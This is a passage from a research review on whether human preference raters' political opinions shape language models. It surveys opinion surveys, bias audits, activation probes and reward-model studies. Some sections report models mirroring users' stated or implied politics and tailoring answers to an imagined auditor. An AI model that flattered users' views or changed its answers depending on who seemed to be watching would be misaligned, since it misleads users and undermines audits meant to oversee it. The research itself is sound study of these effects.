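Raters can also consistently reward answers that match their beliefs only if those beliefs are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

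The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that in 57% the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting, and that in 32% she had formed one on the spot. Inconsistencies on value-laden subjects were mostly in the second group. The participant may have read the answer about Kanye as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Her scores still give some information about what she values, but less than a single label would suggest.

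Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that raters' inconsistency is not random, so it may shift a pool's overall lean rather than only dilute it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

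Part of this difference may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters could look more consistent even if their opinions were no more settled. The dataset also contains judgements of harm rather than choices between answers, and the authors leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Still, the result means that a developer's rules for discarding unreliable raters can change the majority labels. This could happen without much change to the pool's demographic profile, because demographic traits and ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency.

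### Using demographics to estimate a pool's opinions

Developers have published their raters' ages and nationalities but not their politics, so readers may try to infer the politics from the demographics. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much demographics reveal about individual raters. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety. Earlier studies had found demographic effects in all five, which should have made such effects easier to find again.

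The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the label each person gave to each text. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received an ID number instead of these traits. For people whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. For people with no labels in the training data, demographics gave no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which identified them individually.

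This is strong evidence that demographics don't predict an individual rater's labels well, at least for rating texts. It is weaker evidence that they don't affect the labels of a whole pool, because a trait that barely helps predict individual choices can still shift the average. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men choose the answer that favours stricter gun laws. Someone who knew a rater's sex could guess that rater's choice correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But labels from an all-female pool would split 55/45, and a model that initially favoured each side equally often, then was tuned on those labels at β = 0.1, would favour stricter laws in 88% of its answers.

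The PRISM data contain group differences of this kind. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' scores, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose one model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the wider sample less well than one chosen by a representative group. A model chosen by 100 White people tended to suit the sample better on average but non-White participants worse. These results concern which model people liked overall, and the differences may come as much from style or subject matter as from opinion.

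Group averages are also a poor guide to pools that developers have selected. The average opinion of college-educated Americans in their thirties may not match that of the 30 people whom Anthropic kept for their writing, or of the contractors whom OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers. Raters' attitudes are more informative, when researchers can get them. Jiang and colleagues (2024), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that attitudes directly related to the labelling task mattered more than demographics.

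Demographics can therefore suggest which way a large, broadly recruited pool might lean on questions where its groups are known to disagree, but not how 20 or 40 hand-picked people lean on gun control. A developer could measure that directly by asking raters the relevant OpinionQA questions and linking their answers to their preference labels through a pseudonymous code, as Kirk and colleagues did with their participants' profiles. The developer could then also count how often each rater preferred the response that agreed with her own view.

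## Surveys of released models before and after preference training

Researchers have put pollsters' questions to released models and checked which members of the public give similar answers. This is an indirect comparison, because outsiders don't have the raters' own answers to poll questions. If preference labels pass on raters' opinions, a model's answers should resemble those of different people after preference training than before it.

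### The OpinionQA comparison

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations out of date. Four were base models and five had further training. The test used OpinionQA, a dataset the researchers built from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to automation, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans defined by traits such as ideology, income, education and religion.

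The researchers showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They set the "refused" option aside and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%, which gave the model's opinion distribution for that question.

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. Each of the 60 groups resembled the US public as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

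OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been tuned with reinforcement learning, stood out because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Tuning with a low beta would produce answers this uniform, which no large group of people gives to contentious questions.

The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 weren't liberal on every topic, and on religion they were closer to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues also measured the share of topics on which a model most resembled the same group as it did overall. Averaged across traits, this share was 0.575 for text-davinci-003 and 0.562 for the base model davinci, so tuning barely made the model's opinions more consistent.

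### What the alignment score measures

These comparisons rest on a score between 0 and 1. For a question with N ordered options, it is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one opinion distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option counts as 1, as does moving half of it by two options. The largest possible distance is N − 1. The researchers averaged the scores over all questions.

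Suppose a poll asks whether people strongly favour, favour, oppose or strongly oppose stricter gun laws, and a group splits 40/30/20/10. The group's running totals are 40, 70 and 90%. For a model that answers 99/1/0/0, they are 99, 100 and 100%. W is the sum of the differences between the two sets of totals, which is 59 + 30 + 10 = 99 points, or 0.99. The score is therefore 1 − 0.99/3, or 0.67.

| Model's answers | Score against the group | Score against the group's most common answer |
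|---|---|---|
| 99/1/0/0 | 0.67 | over 0.99 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The first model exaggerates the group's opinion and the second reverses it, yet both score 0.67. A model that expresses no opinion, spreading its answers evenly, scores better than both.

This makes the base models' scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's ada, with 350 million parameters against davinci's 175 billion, scored higher than any other model with every ideology, income and education group. A model that small is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion, and fairly even answers would explain its scores. A model that spreads its answers evenly also scores highest with the most divided group. If moderates are more divided than liberals or conservatives, the base models' closeness to them is weak evidence of what those models learned from the web.

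The scores also fell for everyone after tuning. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the score with conservatives dropped from 0.773 to 0.683, and the score with liberals from 0.774 to 0.721. The tuned model's answers were therefore further from those of actual liberals than the base model's were, and the shift away from conservatives was larger.

To test whether text-davinci-003 caricatured a group's opinions, Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with a sharpened version of each group's answers, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. The last column of the table shows the same comparison for the gun question, which helps distinguish the caricature from the reversal.

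### The match with OpenAI's raters

Santurkar and colleagues observed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models "line up with the demographics" of InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had college degrees. But they said they could not conclude that their method identifies who a model's raters were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind the models it sold.

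The match is loose even on the traits that both surveys cover. It holds for education, where text-davinci-003 scored 0.716 with postgraduates and 0.684 with people who had not finished high school, while the base model, davinci, had been closer to the second group. It does not hold for age, where text-davinci-003 scored almost the same with people under 30 (0.700) as with those aged 65 and over (0.698). The gap between those two groups had been much wider for davinci, which scored 0.795 with the younger group and 0.770 with the older.

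Religion is harder to judge. Many of the raters came from the Philippines, which is mostly Catholic, and Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim, while text-davinci-003 was closest to agnostics and atheists. But freelancers with degrees may be less religious than their compatriots, and OpinionQA includes only people living in the United States, so it can't show whether a model has moved towards opinions common in Manila or Dhaka. The most striking part of the apparent match is that the model was liberal, but OpenAI's survey did not cover politics, so we can't tell whether the raters were liberal too.

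A second difficulty is that more than the preference labels changed between davinci and text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues say that two models in between, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained by SFT on demonstrations written by people. The table shows how much closer each model was to liberals than to conservatives, both with the options in Pew's order and with the options shuffled as a check.

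| Model | Training | Pew's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-001 | Demonstrations | +0.008 | +0.030 |
| text-davinci-002 | Demonstrations, on another base model | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| text-davinci-003 | Improved version of text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning | +0.038 | +0.047 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base model | −0.014 | −0.010 |
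| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Instruction-tuned | +0.008 | −0.017 |

*Score with liberals minus score with conservatives, calculated from the scores that Santurkar and colleagues report.*

text-davinci-002 already shows about half of the shift towards liberals between davinci and text-davinci-003 when the answer options are in Pew's order, and about nine-tenths when they are shuffled. Much of the lean may therefore have come from the demonstrations, or from the different base model under text-davinci-002. OpenAI's contractors also wrote demonstrations, so the people it hired could still be the source of the lean, but through those demonstrations rather than through preference labels.

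Santurkar and colleagues single out text-davinci-003 as the model that chooses one option with near-certainty, and it differs from the others in having been trained with reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore better evidence that preference training makes a model's opinions more extreme than that it determines which way they lean.

AI21's tuned model remained closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and Santurkar and colleagues judged that it behaved much like a base model. Its small move towards liberals disappears when the answer options are shuffled, so tuning doesn't necessarily make a model more liberal. But AI21 disclosed little about its methods, and the researchers warn that j1-grande, the model used as the baseline, may have had some instruction tuning. If so, the comparison doesn't show how an untuned model would answer.

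### Other early comparisons

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic held the base model fixed and varied only the amount of RLHF, using test questions that language models had written. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) summarise the findings in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, writing that RLHF led models to express stronger political views and to echo their users' opinions more. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the strong views were typically left-wing, for instance on gun rights. This is cleaner evidence than the OpenAI comparison that preference training changes a model's politics. It also suggests that imprinting and user mirroring can increase together, which makes either one harder to measure.

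*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) supports a similar conclusion. Most of the models it tested gave answers to a questionnaire about moral values that were closest to those of conservatives. The paper suggests that the training text leaned slightly conservative and that reinforcement learning may have corrected this in text-davinci-003, but it did not test that explanation.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) put 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey to a model the company had trained with RLHF and a set of written principles. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even when the researchers asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

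The model also favored one answer far more strongly than people did. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the polls, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy. On this question the model exaggerated the American majority's view, much as text-davinci-003 exaggerated liberal views.

The model's American lean could come from its raters, most of whom were North American, or from its pretraining text, most of which was in English. Durmus and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. If raters' opinions were the main source of the lean, more training on their labels should have increased it.

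Perez and colleagues' result and this one can both be true. A model might state its views more strongly without moving from one country's opinions to another's, particularly if the base model already sounded American. Similarity scores can also miss a change in strength, as the gun example showed for OpinionQA's score. Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, so a switch from "agree strongly" to "agree" counts as much as a switch to "disagree strongly".

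Ryan and colleagues came closer to separating the stages of training. They studied four open chatbots from 2023, built on the small base models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and also had the post-SFT versions of three of them. On 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries, tuning moved the models towards American opinion and away from opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The table gives the figures for Llama 2.

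| Compared with | US advantage before tuning | US advantage after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

*How much more Llama 2's answers resembled those of Americans than those of the other country, in percentage points.*

All the base models resembled Nigerians more than Americans, and all the tuned models resembled Americans more. There was no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

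Human raters chose between answers for only one of these chatbots, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 chose for the other three, and the shift was similar, so a model can evidently move towards American opinion without new human preference labels. GPT-4's choices might have passed on opinions from its own raters, but the demonstrations could equally have caused the shift. Meta has not released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell which step had moved its opinions.

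A test of how well models understand dialects made it possible to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, though it measures skill rather than opinion. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning then changed the results much less. A gap between groups of users that looks like a product of "alignment" can thus arise almost entirely before preference tuning.

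Their last experiment tested whether a reward model's opinions passed into the chatbot it was used to train. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind the chatbot Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. The reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling's own ranking was only weakly related to the reward model's and stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral.

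Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects missing from the prompts used in training. If so, the hypothesis would fail at its fourth link, because a lean in the reward model would not reach the default answers. But the researchers ranked countries for the chatbots by how probable each completed sentence was, and that probability may depend on how common a country's name is as well as on any opinion of the country.

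### Politics in more recent models

Most studies of newer models can't compare them before and after preference training, because the companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't release their base models. These studies can still establish whether a lean exists and how common it is across different developers' models.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the written answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty and whether to allow school vouchers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, comparing models head to head (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

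On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and people saw them as less slanted and trusted them more. The effect on perceived slant was strongest among Republicans. So the models could write balanced answers but did not do so by default, and imprinting would show in the default answers. But reducing the slant with a short instruction does not show which stage of training produced it.

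The study also bears on what raters reward, because its participants judged the quality of answers and stated their party. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers more highly than Democrats did, and the reverse for Democratic-slanted ones, which is belief-matching. But all parties gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. A pool of such raters would tend to reward balance when a balanced answer was available and their own side when both answers were partisan. However, a person may see an answer as unslanted because she agrees with it.

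In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' opinions are from the public's, which isn't the same as how slanted people perceive the models to be. They placed 31 models on the scales that political scientists use for people. To do this, they had the models vote on 495 bills from the 2023–24 Congress, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters.

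How liberal the models appeared depended on the measure and the comparison group. On the main party divide in Congress, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, which the researchers associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Compared with voters, most models were closest to people who call themselves strong Democrats, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

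These averages hide large differences between topics. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. A rater pool could produce this mixture, since its majority opinion can differ by topic, but uneven coverage of topics in the training text could also produce it. The prompts also told the models to "pretend" to be a voter, a judge or a member of Congress, so the answers may reflect how a model portrays such people as well as its default opinions.

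Those defaults matter because chatbots can sway their users' opinions. In the same study, 1,500 people answered policy questions, sometimes after discussing them with a chatbot. Discussing a question made them 5 percentage points more likely to take the chatbot's side.

Later tests have found much the same lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online political tests, ten times each, and nearly all scored as economically left and socially libertarian. Closed models scored 4.5 on cultural progressivism, while models with public weights scored 2.6. The researchers suggest RLHF as a plausible reason for the difference. But developers of open models also use preference training, so comparing the two groups is a poor substitute for comparing models before and after that training.

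The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as alternatives to left-leaning chatbots, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

If each company's raters set its model's politics, this agreement would require many separate pools of raters to lean the same way. That could happen if the companies recruit similar people, but a shared source, such as web text or training data written by other companies' models, would be a simpler explanation. Google's results suggest that a developer can avoid most of the lean, though they don't show whether Google did so through its choice of raters, its instructions to them or some other step.

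### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

The "before" measurement is uncertain because base models often continue a survey question with something other than an answer. In the OpinionQA tests, some models gave the answer letters as little as about 30% of the probability on average, and the rescaling hides this. Davinci also put about 14% on the refusal option, compared with 2% for text-davinci-003. Some apparent changes of opinion may therefore reflect a model learning to fill in a questionnaire. The "after" measurement is also uncertain. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested 11 models with 30 variations of the prompt and found that the wording significantly changed the measured lean. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that such audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

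Even a perfectly measured shift would not identify its cause. Suppose SFT leaves a model evenly divided on stricter gun laws, and preference training at β = 0.1 makes it favour them 90% of the time. By the formula for the optimum, labels split about 55.5 to 44.5 would be enough. Several quite different pools could have produced them:

- Raters split 55.5 to 44.5 on the issue, and all voted for their own side.
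- Raters split 70/30, and belief decided about 27% of their choices.
- Raters were evenly divided, but the answers in favour were slightly better written.
- Raters followed guidelines that happened to favour those answers, whatever they believed themselves.

Only the first two are cases of imprinting, but all four would produce the same result in a survey of the finished model. Finding no shift is just as ambiguous, because any of the hypothesis's four links may have failed, or the model's answers may already have matched the majority's view so closely that the labels had nothing left to change. Changing only the rater pool would distinguish these cases.

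## Checks on whether survey answers show a standing opinion

A model's liberal survey answers could reflect a standing opinion, or the model could be mirroring an imagined pollster. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 help distinguish the two by changing who asks the questions or by having models write essays and articles instead of answering questionnaires.

### The same questions from different askers

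In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 poll questions from the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. For the poll questions, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

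When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. A habit of agreeing with the prompt would not explain this, because agreeing with every Political Compass statement gives a slightly right-wing score. On the full set of poll questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 57–63% of the time. The researchers then asked the 500 questions that most divide the parties while varying the asker's stated identity.

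| Asker's stated identity | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

*Range across the six models.*

A one-sentence introduction moved every model to the Republican side of the midpoint. An introduction from a university researcher auditing AI changed the figures by no more than five percentage points.

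The shift was about eight times as large for conservatives as for progressives, measured by distance from the answers of the asker's own party. This is partly because the models had little room to move left. An imprinted model that also mirrors its users would show the same asymmetry, since its default answers already suit a liberal.

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as an instruction to answer as a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel tried introductions without that ambiguity, in which the asker worked for either the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. The shifts were smaller but equally lopsided, so misread instructions can't explain the whole pattern.

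### Whether models answer for an imagined pollster

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that audits partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit an auditor they infer is liberal. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

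These reports are limited evidence. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4. A model may also give its own preferred answer when asked what someone else wants to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports may not show how a model arrived at its answer.

Their other argument is that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest right when answering conservatives, with a correlation of 0.80. They reason that a model with a fixed ideology should have resisted the shift. But the correlation comes from only six models, and some of it is arithmetic. If two models end up giving conservatives the same answers, the one that started further left must have moved further.

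A small follow-up test gives better evidence on how much of the lean depends on an imagined researcher. It introduced askers with no stated politics and measured how far the models' answers were from Democrats' answers.

| Asker | Distance from Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.25 |
| Unidentified | 0.26 |
| Retiree answering a postal survey | 0.29 |
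| Ordinary American answering a survey | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

*Averages across six models on the 30 most partisan questions, calculated from Törnberg and Schimmel's results. Zero means identical answers.*

The models gave a retiree almost the same answers as an unidentified asker. Tailoring answers to a presumed academic therefore explains little of the lean, unless the models also respond to retirees and ordinary Americans as if they were liberals. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under standard prompts and don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it. Imprinting could explain the rest of the lean, but so could pretraining text, demonstrations or developers' instructions.

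### Cues in ordinary use

People seldom tell a chatbot which party they support, but their choice of words can suggest it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed models. The models' positions also shifted when they answered in their own words.

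Mirroring would produce this result, but so would pretraining, because each term tends to appear in text by people who hold the matching opinion. The study's design does not separate these causes. The researchers also supplied biographies of the user, and stated ideology changed the answers more than race, gender, age or education did.

A model may respond to one kind of cue and ignore another. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on invented news events after telling them the user's political type, the user's opinion, both or neither. The more a model shifted in response to the political type, the less it tended to shift in response to the opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 shifted strongly towards the views it associated with a user's political type, but away from opinions that users stated.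 A test that varied only stated opinions would have missed the first of these shifts. However, the prompts that gave a political type also told the models they were writing for the person described, which may have encouraged them to tailor their answers.

Chatbots can also learn about a user from earlier conversations. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the November midterms for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The participants' accounts sent each election question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told whether memory was on.

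Turning memory on moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. The change was subtle, and the judges found an outright endorsement in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers call these results preliminary and say the numbers may change.

This shift looks much smaller than those in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, but the two studies used different measures. Many of the Princeton questions were requests for information, such as where the candidates stood on corruption, which leave less room for opinion than poll questions do. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison may understate mirroring. The comparison also can't detect imprinting, because any lean that ChatGPT shows to everyone is present whether memory is on or off and cancels out.

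### Writing tasks instead of questionnaires

Multiple-choice questions may suggest to a model that a pollster is asking, and a request for a blog post should weaken that cue. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates and had one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, classify the stance of each text.

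Every model had a clear default stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on the issue took that stance. GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side on 111 issues and was consistently neutral on 69. Some of the issues it took a side on were uncontroversial, such as racism and domestic violence. For 20 issues, the researchers had opinion data from US visitors to a voting-advice website, and on 17 of them all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. But Democrats were almost evenly divided on the ethics of the death penalty, while the models wrote against it far more often than for it.

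The left lean therefore also appears outside questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues could not determine its cause, but note that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness. In that case, the opinion would come from a general principle rather than from raters' views on marriage.

A writing prompt can also push a model towards a position. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared templates with more natural prompts written by a language model. When the request was neutral, the templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction the issue's wording suggested. For example, IssueBench includes the issue "the reduction of carbon emissions", and an essay on that subject is more likely to explain how to cut emissions than to oppose cutting them.

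The same problem affects *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology. The researchers translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 political issues, mostly policy proposals. They requested 148,302 texts from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The models' positions were numerically closest to those of the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

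This is weak evidence that the models have no lean. Some of the supposedly neutral requests were worded in favor of the proposal, such as one for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly against any proposal in this condition. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed.

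The distance measure also hides differences between parties. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances they report are between 1.45 and 1.92.

Differences between models are more informative here, because every model received the same requests. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five averaged about zero. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's positions with Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to share his views. If she is right, those positions come from the developer rather than a rater pool.

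Even when a writing request is anonymous, its language is a clue about the reader. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models the same requests in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, the share of GPT-4o-mini's texts that were wholly positive rose from 6.0% in English to 22.1% in Chinese. Across all the issues, the language of the request affected the models' stances slightly more than whether the developer was American or Chinese. A model might be adapting to a Chinese reader, or drawing on the opinions in Chinese training text.

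### Partisan structure inside a model

Questionnaires and writing tasks measure only what a model writes. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after tuning. She recorded the tuned model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at one of its 32 layers as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She then trained a classifier on these activations to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The classifier gives a direction in the activations, with values toward one end looking more like those for Republican tweets and values toward the other looking more like those for Democratic tweets.

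Tam next gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each fell along this direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, but the tuned model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model's completions took sides, though not always the same one. They included the claims that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The tuned model's completions described the policies or listed arguments on each side.

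Tuning had muted the partisan expression without removing the structure behind it. The tuned model's activations still separated the two parties' tweets well, and in earlier experiments, pushing them along the partisan direction had made its answers partisan. Tam concludes that tuning cut the connection between this structure and the model's output. Her main evidence is that pushes along directions associated with particular political themes changed the base model's text but left the tuned model's text balanced. However, these pushes moved the partisan score by less than 1.5 points, compared with 12 for an equivalent push along the full direction, so the tuned model may just need a stronger push.

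The comparison with the base model is also uncertain. Tam trained the classifier only on the tuned version, and she warns that its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship. The tuning also included SFT, so the change between the two versions can't be attributed to preference labels alone.

Recognising a Republican tweet is different from agreeing with it. A model needs the same knowledge to mirror a Republican user as to express Republican opinions by default, so finding this structure doesn't distinguish mirroring from imprinting.

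Tam also suggests that models may lean left in questionnaires because they have to choose an answer when they would otherwise give both sides. Yet when Röttger and colleagues tested the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, it consistently took a side on 100 of the 212 issues, so its neutrality evidently depends on the task.

### Measurements that separate imprinting from mirroring

The average of a model's answers to liberal and conservative askers estimates its standing lean, and the difference between them measures mirroring. Suppose that before preference training, a model favours stricter gun laws in 55% of its answers to liberals and 45% of its answers to conservatives, and that afterwards the figures are 95% and 55%. The average has risen from 50% to 75% and the difference from 10 points to 40, so preference training has increased both the standing lean and the mirroring.

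On Törnberg and Schimmel's 500 questions, this calculation shows that models with similar default answers can have different standing leans. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to Democrats on only 14–15% of questions when a conservative asked. For both, the average is between 50% and 54%, so by this measure they have almost no standing lean. For the model whose answers changed least when a conservative asked, the average is between 64% and 68%.

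An average near 50% doesn't rule out imprinting, though, because strong mirroring can override a default opinion once the asker declares a side. The test therefore also needs askers who state no politics, such as the student and the retiree. Rewording the question can't replace these askers. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which large models gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases, but a model could do that while still adapting to whoever asked.

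An audit should also include writing tasks, since a lean that appears only in multiple-choice answers may come from the format. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), for example, asks models whether they agree with a politician's post and separately has them write a reply to it.

To link a standing lean to preference training, researchers would need to run all of these checks on the same model before and after that training. A rise in the average would then show that the training had changed the model's default opinions, though not why.

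## Probes of reward models: whose opinions they score highly

A reward model is trained on preference labels, so if raters' opinions pass into models, its scores should reflect them before any later tuning step amplifies or dilutes them. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, typically by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then training the result on labelled pairs. A tendency to score some opinions higher can therefore come from the labels or from the existing model, called the starting model here because it may be a base model or an already tuned one.

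### From scores to an opinion distribution

To compare a reward model with a poll, researchers have to turn its scores into shares. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, does this with a function called softmax:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers offered)

With two answers, the softmax over their rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula, so applying it to a perfectly fitted reward gap gives the split in the labels. If every rater chooses the answer they agree with, that split matches the distribution of the raters' opinions.

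The scale of the scores varies widely between reward models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average difference per occupation was about 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute this to the models' scales and warn against comparing raw scores across models. Some developers don't use plain Bradley–Terry training. ArmoRM, for example, predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them.

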